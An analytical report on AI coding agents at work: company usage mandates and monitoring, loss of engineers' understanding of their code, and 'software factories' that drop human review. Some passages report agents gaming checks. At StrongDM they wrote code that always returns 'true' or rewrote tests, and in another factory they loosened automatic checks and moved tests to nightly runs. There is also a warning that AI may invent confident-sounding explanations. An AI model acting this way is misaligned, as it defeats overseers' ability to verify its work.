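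Meta's keystroke logging is much closer to Taylor's collection of craft knowledge than a token count is. When an engineer corrects an agent, she leaves a record of her judgement, and a company with enough such records might need her less. But Meta gave a narrower reason for the logging: its models were bad at things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Knowing how to use these doesn't make an engineer hard to replace. Meta also said that it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. Because it develops AI models, it had a use for examples of people working at computers, whatever its attitude to its engineers. It was also planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from May, so saving on wages is at least as plausible a motive as weakening the employees who stayed.

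At first Meta did not let staff opt out. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It later suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta has indicated that participation will be optional if the programme restarts, which suggests that the company did not consider the data worth a long dispute with its staff.

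Monitoring can give managers more power even if they introduced it for another purpose. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor quoted in the Reuters report, said that awareness of surveillance shifts power at work towards the employer. It may also make people more careful about what they say.

### Amazon revises its guidelines

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo that Amazon published on 27 October 2026, telling its software engineers about a new description of their role. Amazon's engineering leaders admit that they have sometimes measured token use, adoption of AI tools and numbers of code changes, because long-term results are slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends. They call these metrics "deeply flawed" and warn that turning them into targets could make software more expensive and more complicated.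 They consider it "a finding, not a failing" if current AI tools do not help with someone's work.

By then, costs had become hard to ignore. Uber reportedly used up its annual Claude Code budget by April because the tool spread among its engineers faster than the company had expected. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report about an unnamed company that set no limits on employees' use of Claude and unintentionally ran up a $500 million bill in one month. As early as July, The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) had linked changes in companies' incentives to these costs.

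Amazon kept its metrics, though. The leaders write that AI use has correlated well with the results that matter, and that engineers may use the figures, with care, to think about their careers and their organisation's performance. They advise managers to look at teams at the 10th percentile of adoption to learn why they are not using AI effectively, and at teams at the 90th to check that heavy use brings matching gains. Tilo notes that the leaders do not say whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

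The correlation is not strong evidence that using AI improves delivery, because Amazon's best teams may have been the first to adopt it. Chen and Stratton found that agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work, so if managers judge delivery partly by counting code changes, heavy AI users will look better even when they finish little more.

The memo also says that an engineer who gains nothing from AI should document why, share this with her peers and manager, and look for solutions. Shopify's rule put a similar burden on teams that wanted to hire a person. At both companies, people who want to work without AI have to justify it, whereas engineers used to choose many of their tools without having to explain why.

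### Retreat, or a change of form?

Kraft believed that managers would accept some inefficiency to keep their authority. Amazon's managers objected to pointless AI use once it became expensive, which is some evidence against him. The advice about the 90th percentile also suggests that the aim is productivity, because a manager who mainly wanted engineers to be replaceable would have little reason to ask whether the heaviest users deliver more.

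But a company can drop a target and go on monitoring. Seamans says that Mimecast does not reward people for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. AI agents still send its managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide results that Seamans considers "almost unachievable" without rethinking the work around AI, and employees who do not think this way would tend to get poor ratings. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate than a token count, so it gives managers a better view of what people do.

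If setting a usage target and removing it both count as evidence of a control motive, then nothing could count against one. A company that pays for tokens also has an ordinary reason to track who uses them, just as it tracks travel expenses. Dropping a target would be stronger evidence against a control motive if the company also deleted its records of individual use, or let engineers with good results refuse agents without giving a reason. Goldman Sachs comes closest, because it judges teams by their speed, but it can still look up any individual's use.

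### Other reasons to give the order

Companies may need to push people to use AI because learning to use it takes time before it saves any. Suppose an engineer needs 60 hours to learn to work well with agents and then saves three hours a week. The company gets its time back after 20 weeks. But if her manager judges her on what she finishes in the next 13 weeks, she will still be 21 hours behind, so she has good reason to keep her old methods unless someone tells her to change. Lütke's memo fits this explanation, and so does Meta's advice to staff to use agents even if it slowed them down at first. The explanation also answers Dash's question, because a smartphone was useful on the first day.

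However, the effort of learning to use AI is a better reason to give employees time and training than to rank them, and it justifies pressure only until they have learned. Osmonbekov reports that in September 2026, about 18 months after Lütke's memo, he was complaining about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review. By then some of Lütke's staff were using AI heavily but had not learned to use it well.

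Executives may also want to impress investors or customers. Amazon sells AI tools to many of its customers, and Terkowitz writes that its vision of the engineer's role can serve as a model for them. But a company that wanted only publicity could make an announcement without keeping records on individual engineers, which investors never see.

Copying probably explains much of the timing of these mandates. Dash credits Lütke with starting a trend for "AI-first" memos. In October 2026, *Our most prolific engineers* (Kobie, 2026) added Amazon to a growing list of companies telling engineers to stop using AI for the sake of it. Companies that follow each other in adopting a policy, and then in partly dropping it within two years, probably did not base it on a careful analysis of their own engineers' bargaining power. But copying does not explain why the first company acted, and executives may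 copy a rule because they like the control it gives them.

Finally, managers may need to justify money they have already spent. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, reports that 78% had adopted Claude Code, more than any other tool, but only 50% used it daily. A manager who has bought fixed-price licences that go unused has to justify the expense, and ordering people to use them adds nothing to it. When the vendor charges by the token, the same order increases the bill. Companies changed their tone as costs rose, as we would expect if managers were watching their budgets, whether to defend an old purchase or simply to avoid waste.

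### Which engineers do managers press hardest?

Most of the known mandates cover everyone. Lütke's applied to the whole company, and JPMorgan's to all its technologists. If managers wanted bargaining power, we would expect them to press hardest on engineers who are difficult to replace. Uniform rules fit better with a wish for predictability, or with a policy copied from a competitor. In Adaptavist's survey, 57% of experienced developers said that expectations about AI had made them more anxious about their careers, against 52% of those early in theirs. This difference fits the bargaining explanation, but it is small, and experienced developers are not always hard to replace.

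If managers care mainly about productivity, they should exempt people who do better without AI. Amazon now does so in principle, and Google's managers may disregard an engineer's usage. The quota of 90% AI-generated code that Merz reported at Meta suggests that productivity is not the main aim there, because it makes no allowance for work where AI does not help.

Shopify's hiring rule fits the bargaining explanation badly. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, a firm worried about its engineers' power hires more people than it needs, so that each of them matters less. Shopify made hiring harder, which leaves it more dependent on each engineer it has unless AI can take over the work. Meta's behaviour fits the explanation only in part. It began replacing several distinct jobs with the general title "AI builder", as a company that wanted interchangeable staff might do. But it also moved "strong" engineers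 into a new team to build its agents, and it will depend heavily on them.

Managers' aims would be clearest from how they treat an engineer who does excellent work but hardly uses AI. A manager who wants output should leave her alone. One who wants predictability should press her to use AI as much as anyone else. One who wants to depend less on particular people should press her harder than her colleagues if she is the only one who understands an important part of the system. Finding out which of these happens would require comparing the ratings of engineers who deliver similar results but use AI to different degrees. Companies such as JPMorgan and Mimecast already collect the usage figures needed.

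## Who understands the system when AI agents write the code?

Companies can count how often their engineers use AI, but these counts don't measure how well the engineers understand the software. Judging whether a change is safe requires that understanding. When people wrote all the code, they gained much of it by doing the work. A company that uses coding agents can have working software that nobody has learned this way. Braverman would have expected the knowledge to pass to managers, but managers may not acquire it either.

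### Programming as theory building

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of what they have built, and that the program's text and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

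Naur thought that a programmer's theory of a program goes beyond the documents in three ways. Suppose a hospital's program blocks a second dose of a certain drug within six hours of the first. A programmer with a theory of the program can explain how this rule matches the world. The six hours start when a nurse gives the drug, not when a doctor prescribes it. She can also explain why the limit is six hours. Most patients could safely have another dose after four, but the hospital wanted one limit that would also protect people with weak kidneys. And when the intensive care unit asks for an exception, she can see where it belongs in the program and what else it would affect.

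Naur thought better documents would not fully close the gap. To fit a new demand into a program, someone has to recognise that it resembles something the program already does. He held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can reduce the resemblances between faces, tunes or the tastes of wines to rules.

His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group was highly motivated and received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the second group's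 compiler without such advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance, but they regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

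Both cases came from Naur's own experience or from people he knew, so they cannot show how often documents fall short. The compiler case is more about good design than about safety, since the second group finished a working compiler. The monitoring case is closer to a safety judgement, because when a system behaves unexpectedly, someone may have to work out why before it does harm. In Naur's account, the people with the documents could not always do this.

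### Cognitive debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, applied Naur's idea to teams that use AI. She uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of the software it runs. She distinguishes this from technical debt, which consists of problems in the code such as hurried shortcuts, and from intent debt, which consists of missing records of what a system is for and why the team built it as it did.

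The six-hour limit in the hospital's program would create technical debt if it appeared in nine places, because a programmer could change eight and miss the ninth. It would create intent debt if no document said why the limit was six hours, and cognitive debt if nobody on the team knew what depended on it. An agent could quickly merge the nine places into one and write a clear description of the result, but the team would know no more than before unless someone read the description. Storey therefore thinks that AI may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. She adds that people can repair messy code later but may never recover a reason that no one wrote down.

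Storey's main example, from a blog post, is a team of students building a product in an entrepreneurship course. She recalls that by week seven or eight they could not make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. When she talked to them, none of them could explain certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The messy code may have caused more of the problem than she thought, and students in a hurry are not a typical engineering team. But if her account is right, a team can stop understanding its own software within two months, even if no one leaves.

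### Finding errors in generated code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (November 2026) tested whether people understand code less well when AI has generated it. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks each. Participants solved one by hand and one with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then planted errors in both of their solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. Participants did not know in advance that they would have to find these errors, so they had no special reason to study the code.

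| | Written by hand | Generated with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors found** | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| **Average length of search** | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| **Time per error found (model estimate)** | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| **Share of marked errors that were wrong** | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants did much better with generated code than with code they had never seen, and somewhat worse than with their own. The difference between generated and handwritten code was only just statistically significant. The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to 14.5, and searching for errors took only half a minute longer. But participants missed 20% of the errors in generated code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and missed errors usually matter more for safety than an extra half minute of searching.

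Participants did not use the time they saved to check the generated code more thoroughly. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they tested the two solutions, and ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done." People who kept more of the chatbot's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. This may be because they learned less, or because less engaged people copy more and search less carefully.

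The results for unseen code are probably the most relevant to coding agents. These participants knew what the code was supposed to do but had not read it before, which is roughly the position of an engineer who approves a plan and leaves the rest to agents. They missed a third of the errors. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because this code contained five errors and the other solutions four.)

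Oertel and colleagues also summarise several earlier experiments. In Anthropic's January 2026 trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 developers learned to use a Python library that was new to them. Those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards than those who did not, especially if they had let the AI write the code. The quiz measured a skill that developers could use on other projects rather than system knowledge, which concerns one particular program. An engineer needs both to judge a change. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

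In another experiment, 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. However, a study of 21 people found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI, though participants who let the AI steer them did well only while they had its help.

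### What happens over months and years?

These small experiments are weak evidence about teams that maintain the same system for years. Oertel and colleagues' participants wrote one short piece of code per task and searched it for errors in the same session. They said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Such memories fade, so after a year programmers may not know code they wrote by hand much better than generated code. But the gap in understanding may also grow with time, because people who understand one part of a system find it easier to understand the next.

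The experiment also used a fairly weak AI model. When the researchers gave it only the description of one of the three tasks, its first attempt failed all ten times, so participants often had to step in. Engineers have less reason to look closely at a stronger agent's work, but that work also contains fewer errors.

For longer periods we have mainly anecdotes. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources from February 2025 to September 2026. Many of the writers said that because the code worked and passed its tests, no one noticed the missing knowledge until someone had to change the code or deal with an incident. One contrasted "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" with a four-hour investigation when no one did. Another warned that developers who lack this knowledge cannot respond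 to incidents properly or work out how someone might attack the system.

The accounts in the review describe how the problem looks to people who think they have it. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. The search used phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", and engineers who understand their systems well have little reason to write about it. Sources peaked in March 2026, the month after the blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review.

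### From writing code to supervising it

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional engineers who used AI, the first in October 2024 and the second six months later. Of the 158 engineers in the first survey, 95 also completed the second. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, but they reported spending only slightly more time on code review and, on average, less time on testing.

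Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the effort went into what they call supervisory engineering work: directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. For example, an engineer may describe a task, reject the first answer, rephrase the task and repair the second answer, without considering any of this code review. No single activity changed significantly between the surveys, but the overall balance shifted from creating code towards verifying it. The share of engineers who named maintainability as their main concern about AI rose from 3% to 19%, perhaps because they had begun to maintain the code it had produced.

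People can keep a good understanding of a system while supervising the agents that write its code. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke describes running two or three agents at a time and comparing their work with his own mental model of the system. He rejects about 80% of it almost immediately and reviews the rest carefully, and only about a tenth ends up in his pull requests. His model is less detailed than when he wrote every line, but he points out that without a model of his own he would accept most of the agents' work.

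Goedecke's method depends on having time to check the agents' work, and perhaps also on agents being wrong often enough to keep him alert. If each engineer's agents produce 70 pull requests a week, as Lopopolo's did, an engineer who does nothing but review them for 40 hours has about 34 minutes for each. Research on earlier automation gives some reason to worry when people stop checking. Vella and Blincoe cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which people were slower to take over from a failed decision aid because they had been watching the problem instead of working on it. Vella and Blincoe regard supervising an AI assistant as more active than this. That description seems right for Goedecke, but much less so for a team that no longer reads its code.

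The surveys relied on engineers' own accounts of what they were doing, left out anyone who had given up on AI, and ended before agents that work largely alone became common. They are better evidence that the job was changing than of what the job is now.

### Where does the knowledge go?

According to the sociological interviews about AI mandates, engineers still hold the knowledge of their work. However, fewer engineers may now have that knowledge. One writer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review described work becoming concentrated in a small group that knows the system deeply and maintains its security-critical parts. A company that adopted agents to depend less on particular engineers could come to depend more on this group.

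Braverman expected managers to gain what workers lost, as Taylor's planners did. A manager can now ask an agent to describe a system without going through her engineers, which may weaken their control over information. But she gets a description rather than what Naur called a theory. If she has not worked on the system, she may not notice when the description is wrong. Managers can learn about their engineers from the usage figures that companies collect, but not about the software. None of these studies tested what managers know about their systems. Vella and Blincoe's respondents included some managers and architects, but the results do not separate them from the other respondents.

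In some ways engineers are becoming the planners. One developer quoted in the review used to feel like a craftsman and now feels like "a factory manager". But Taylor's planners had studied every step they told the machinists to take, while an engineer who directs agents may not know how the agents carried out her instructions.

The knowledge is more likely to end up in the company's own records, including the instructions it writes for agents. Files like those that Lopopolo's team wrote for Codex make people easier to replace even if no manager reads them. However, they contain only what someone thought to record. When instructions are vague, an agent fills the gaps with assumptions, which may never be added to the files. One writer observed that when a senior engineer leaves, her understanding partly survives in notes, messages and other people's memories, whereas what an agent works out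 during a session is lost when it ends. A company can save the session's log, but someone still has to know that the log matters.

The AI supplier sells the general ability to read, change and explain code. Another writer complained that programmers now need a subscription for work that once required only a keyboard and a text editor. A company that cannot understand its own software without an agent depends less on its engineers and more on its supplier. Dependence on a supplier may be milder, because a rival's agent can read the same files, while an engineer who resigns takes her knowledge with her. But the supplier does not know why the hospital chose six hours and is not responsible for finding out.

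Some of the knowledge therefore never reaches any person. Suppose the hospital's engineers had told an agent only to prevent overdoses, and the agent had chosen the six-hour limit itself. Nobody would ever have known the reason for the limit. Braverman's theory explains how workers can lose knowledge, but he assumed that managers would collect it to direct the work. Managers who use agents can get the work done without collecting it, so a company can become less dependent on its engineers without its managers understanding the software any better. This is worse for safety than what Braverman predicted, because an inspector could at least have questioned Taylor's planners.

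### The next generation of experts

In ten or twenty years, companies will also need people who can judge software. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. The interviews took place in South Korea in March 2026. The senior engineers generally said AI let them do the simple coding, debugging and documentation they would once have given to juniors. One of them, who had founded a start-up, had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw "no impact whatsoever". This is the closest of these cases to Braverman's prediction, because the owner is himself an engineer and presumably understands much of the work his employees used to do.

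The founder had learned his trade through the same kind of work, writing code as told and debugging it every day. Yu and Moon argue that people learn from the mistakes they make in such tasks. One senior engineer said that seniors are people who know how work should not be done, and that juniors can no longer learn this from bad examples. Another said that generating code had come to take very little effort, while verifying it took a great deal. A student said he had earned the same grade in two similar university courses but learned much more in one, because in the other he had mainly become better at using ChatGPT.

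Some senior engineers disagreed. One at a large company said that what juniors did and learned there had not really changed. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect them. Another engineer expected that children who grow up building things with AI will already be at a senior level when they start work.

Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own networks, and the juniors could describe university but not working life. South Korea is also unusual, since about half of its workers use AI in their jobs, almost twice the American rate. The interviews describe how expertise could disappear, but not how often it does. The shortage of junior jobs also has causes other than AI. Yu and Moon cite evidence that entry-level employment in the occupations most exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

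If they are right, the damage may not appear for years, because a company that stops training juniors still has senior engineers who can judge changes. Some other industries deliberately maintain people's skills. The US aviation regulator urges airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, and American nuclear operators must regularly practise for emergencies on simulators. A software company that wanted the same protection would have to pay people to do work that an agent could do faster.

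### Did anyone understand the system before?

No one person has ever understood all of a large software system. Storey accepts this and says a team needs only enough shared understanding to make changes safely. Goedecke adds that programmers have always relied on layers they do not know in detail, such as the operating system. Human teams were also bad at foreseeing how the parts of a system would interact, so we should compare AI-assisted teams with human teams whose knowledge was incomplete.

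This reply is only partly convincing for safety. A reviewer can judge a change without knowing the whole system, but she needs to be able to find someone who knows each part the change touches. An operating system has maintainers who understand it, and so many users that someone has probably already run into its worst faults. The hospital's dosing program has only its own team and far fewer users, so if that team does not understand it, there is nobody else to ask.

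Agents can also explain old code on request. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory of a program from its documents alone, and preferred to let a new team write the program afresh. Sweigart (2025) disagrees in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, arguing that people can slowly reconstruct a program's design from its code, and that documents usually fall short because companies neglect them. Agents make reconstructing the design much faster. Goedecke reports that they form and test hypotheses about how a system works, and sometimes find a bug before he does. They have to start again in each session, but he expects that to improve.

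How much this helps with a safety judgement depends on the question. If the hospital asks what would happen without the six-hour limit, an agent can trace the effects through the code and run the program to check. It may well do better than an engineer who last looked at the code two years ago. But if the hospital asks why the limit is six hours and nobody recorded the reason, the code may not contain the answer. One writer in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warned that AI may then invent a confident-sounding reason. If the agent guessed that the limit was a billing rule, the team might remove a limit that protects patients.

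Someone also has to ask an agent about dangers, whereas an engineer who remembers the patients with weak kidneys will probably mention them as soon as she hears about the request from intensive care. A team can tell an agent to look for dangers in every change, and it may find some that people would miss, but it can't take account of a fact that is in neither its training nor the hospital's records.

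Companies lost knowledge of their systems through staff turnover long before AI. Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. It may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently when someone wants to change it. System Development Corporation routinely dispersed its teams when a project ended. When everyone who wrote a program has left, an agent that can read the code adds to what the company knows, so AI probably improves safety oversight of such programs.

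The reply is weaker for systems that still have a team. A manager notices when an engineer resigns and can arrange a handover, but cognitive debt can grow while everyone is still employed and every component has a named owner. Someone who asks that owner whether a change is safe will probably get an answer, but may not be able to tell how much the owner knows.

It is unclear how well owners can judge their own understanding. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their understanding of a solution higher also tended to find its errors faster, so they had some idea of how well they understood it. But before they looked for errors, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings thought they understood the generated code exactly as well as their own. Storey also cites Shaw and Nave's finding that people who accept AI answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is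 wrong.

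## Can specifications, tests and AI reviewers replace people who know the code?

A company may not need anyone who understands its code if it can reliably tell from a program's behaviour that the program is safe. Programmers already rely on compilers this way, since hardly anyone reads the machine instructions they produce. In 2025 a few teams began to treat all their code like this. Their best argument is that AI testers and reviewers now catch many faults that people miss. But a test can only compare a program with what somebody thought it should do, so the approach is weakest where the specification is wrong.

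### How StrongDM's factory works

StrongDM sells software that controls who may use a company's computer systems. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, and two colleagues, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, set out to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. McCarthy (2026) gives the team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People must not write code, and they must not review it.

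A project starts from what the team calls a seed. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, this can be a traditional specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. People decide what StrongDM calls "intent": what the system should do, which situations it has to handle and which constraints matter. Agents then write the code, run it and revise it.

The agents soon began to take shortcuts. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", or it could rewrite any test that the team stored with the code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them where the coding agents could not see them. A scenario might describe a new employee who asks for access to a shared folder, gets it, and loses it when she changes teams.

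To run such scenarios, the team had agents build working copies of six outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports that the agents worked from the services' public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the code libraries that customers use to connect to the real services. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

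An AI model often judges the results. The team's main measure, called satisfaction, is the share of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The agents keep revising the program until it consistently passes the hidden scenarios.

### The case for doing without human reviewers

Willison, a programmer who visited StrongDM's team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an external testing team, which is expensive but very effective. StrongDM's agents can do this kind of testing day and night, and few companies ever paid people to test so thoroughly.

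Human review is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, studied two other AI factories, both of which kept human approval. In one, about 30 agents maintained a tool that applies security patches. The number of changes merged each day rose from about two to about 35, and one reviewer approved 502 changes without requesting any revisions. Yet at least 25 of the 450 problems the factory recorded as fixed had been fixed incorrectly. Other agents, hunting for bugs, reported most of these within a day. The factory corrected 14 before release, and seven reached users.

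The best measurements of AI reviewers come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs that had each introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people discovered the rest later. AI reviewers received each original change without being told that it contained a bug, and a review counted as a success if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

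The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. An earlier version had caught 47.7% five months before, in February 2026, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Claude Opus 5 also caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Reviewing each change cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. A company deciding whether to stop human review should compare the AI reviewer with the tired colleague who would otherwise review the code, and on this evidence the AI reviewer may well do better.

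### Few results so far

McCarthy says his factory works, but he gives no figures for defects, outages or security holes, and does not compare its software with software written by people. Willison saw working demonstrations three months after the team started, so the method is fast. But the demonstrations don't show how often the software gives access to someone who shouldn't have it, which matters most for a security product.

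The satisfaction score would not necessarily answer it either. Suppose the agents run 10,000 simulated tasks and 9,990 go well. The score is 99.9%, but a dismissed employee might have kept her access in all ten of the other runs. Someone has to decide that this failure is much worse than a slow login. They also have to write a scenario that tests whether the employer is satisfied, since the employee would be satisfied with keeping her access.

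Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Taylor and Chauhan had left StrongDM to found Software Dark Factories Inc, which helps other companies build factories of this kind. Delinea, another security company, has bought StrongDM, according to Security MEA's *Delinea Completes the Acquisition of StrongDM*. Neither event shows whether the software is sound, but the departures would make a good test of the method. If specifications and scenarios can replace people who know the code, StrongDM's products should have needed no more repairs after two of the factory's three founders left than they did before.

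Others have tried something similar. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* describes engineers "everywhere" building factories to avoid becoming the bottleneck, and Jiang and Lysenko list Stripe, Spotify and Uber among the companies with their own platforms for coding agents. But companies with such platforms may still read their code.

In July 2025, HumanLayer, a small software company, stopped reading the code that its agents wrote. Its co-founder Dex Horthy reports in *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) that a fault eventually appeared which better prompts and more research could not fix. An engineer had to investigate code that people had stopped reading months earlier, while users went without the service. The experiment lasted about four months, according to *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026), and HumanLayer then went back to human review.

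Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. Training rewards a model when its fix passes the tests, but a badly structured program may not become hard to change until months later, when it is very hard to trace the problem to one decision. He admits that he can't prove from existing benchmarks that agents let programs decay, and his experience comes from one company using 2025 models. Still, his explanation gives a reason to doubt that higher test scores alone will prevent this decay.

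### Who connects the specification to the program?

In System Development Corporation's factory in the 1970s, designers and programmers made the many small decisions that no specification covered, so they knew how the specification connected to the program.

At StrongDM the agents make these decisions, and they have many to make when the seed is only a few sentences long. StrongDM's *Techniques* recommends separating fully specified work from work that still needs a conversation with a person. This is sensible, but someone has to judge when a specification is complete, and a missing requirement is easy to overlook.

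The team has also built a database that stores its agents' conversations and the output of their tools. Someone who wants to know why a program behaves as it does could have an agent search these records, whereas in the 1970s she would have asked a programmer.

### Why shared assumptions matter more than extra checks

The hospital program is meant to block a second dose of a drug within six hours of the first, but suppose its specification wrongly counts the six hours from when a doctor prescribes the drug. If a nurse gave the first dose three hours after it was prescribed, the program would allow the second just three hours later. The agents would write code that follows the specification, the tests would check that it does, and an AI reviewer would find that the code and the specification agree, so the dangerous error would go uncaught.

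Suppose a program has 100 dangerous flaws and tests catch 80 of them. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of flaws would miss four of the other 20, assuming it is as likely to catch a flaw that the tests missed as any other flaw.

Now suppose that ten of the 20 flaws that the tests missed come from a wrong specification, which the reviewer also takes to be correct. It catches none of those ten. It catches eight of the other ten, so 12 flaws remain, three times as many as before. A second reviewer that works from the same specification will hardly help:

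| Checks | Dangerous flaws left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 20 |
| Tests and one fully independent reviewer | 4 |
| Tests and one reviewer that accepts the specification | 12 |
| Tests and two reviewers that accept the specification | 10.4 |
| Tests and a reviewer that accepts the specification but is otherwise perfect | 10 |
| Tests, one reviewer that accepts the specification, and a person who catches half of the specification's errors and nothing else | 7 |

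In general, if tests miss a share *m* of the flaws, a share *s* of those comes from an assumption that every reviewer makes, and each of *n* reviewers independently catches a share *r* of the rest, then the share that remains is

*m* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ].

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below *m* × *s*, which is 10% in this example. The person in the last row finds only five flaws, so she is not a good reviewer by ordinary standards. But she is more useful than a perfect reviewer that accepts the specification, because she questions the specification itself, which the other checks don't test.

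Those numbers are invented, but Yang and colleagues found that real checks overlap too. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so bugs that are hard for people to catch tend to be hard for AI also. Together, people and AI caught 82.1% of the bugs. They would have caught about 86% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

AI reviewers overlap with each other much more. One OpenAI model caught about 57% of the bugs in a single review. If three of its reviews had missed bugs independently, they would have caught 92% between them. When Yang and colleagues combined three reviews into one list, the top five comments on that list caught about 61%, at more than three times the cost. The merging may have lost some good findings, which would explain part of the shortfall. But reviews from three different models, one of them from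 another company, did no better, at about 60%. Adding a reviewer from a different supplier may therefore provide less independence than one would hope.

Some of the failures show how reviewers come to share an error. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, one line did not do what the code's author had described. Every model that Yang and colleagues examined approved the line, because both the description and a comment in the code stated the intended behaviour. In another case, Claude Opus 5 assumed a faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

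StrongDM's method reduces this danger in one respect, because the coding agents cannot fit their code to scenarios they have not seen. But a hidden scenario can still be wrong. If the person who wrote the hospital's specification also wrote its scenarios, both would make the mistake of counting from the prescription. A nurse who had never read the specification would probably write a scenario that exposed the mistake. Similarly, if Okta's documentation contains an error, an agent may build it into both the program and the copy of Okta used to test it, and the two will work together until a customer connects the real Okta. StrongDM's use of customers' code libraries helps, since Okta's real users have already found many of the errors in those libraries.

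Agents may also change the checks. In the patching factory that Jiang and Lysenko studied, agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic checks, and seven of those 40 loosened them. Agents also made the checks faster by moving the longest tests to a nightly run, after the code had been merged. The researchers found no sign of deliberate cheating, and people approved the changes. Each change may have been reasonable, but a company that judges its factory by the share of code changes that pass would see an improvement even if the software had become worse.

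### What people and machines each add

A person who knows what a program is for can notice that something is missing. An AI reviewer checking a change to the dosing program sees the added and removed lines. A pharmacist may know that the hospital has just started stocking a slow-release version of the drug, and that six hours between doses is too short for it. No line of code is wrong, and a search of the whole repository would not reveal the problem.

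Someone also has to judge which harms matter. A program that blocks too many doses leaves patients in pain, and one that blocks too few may poison them. An AI agent can list both consequences and may know the medical literature better than anyone on the team, but the hospital has to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

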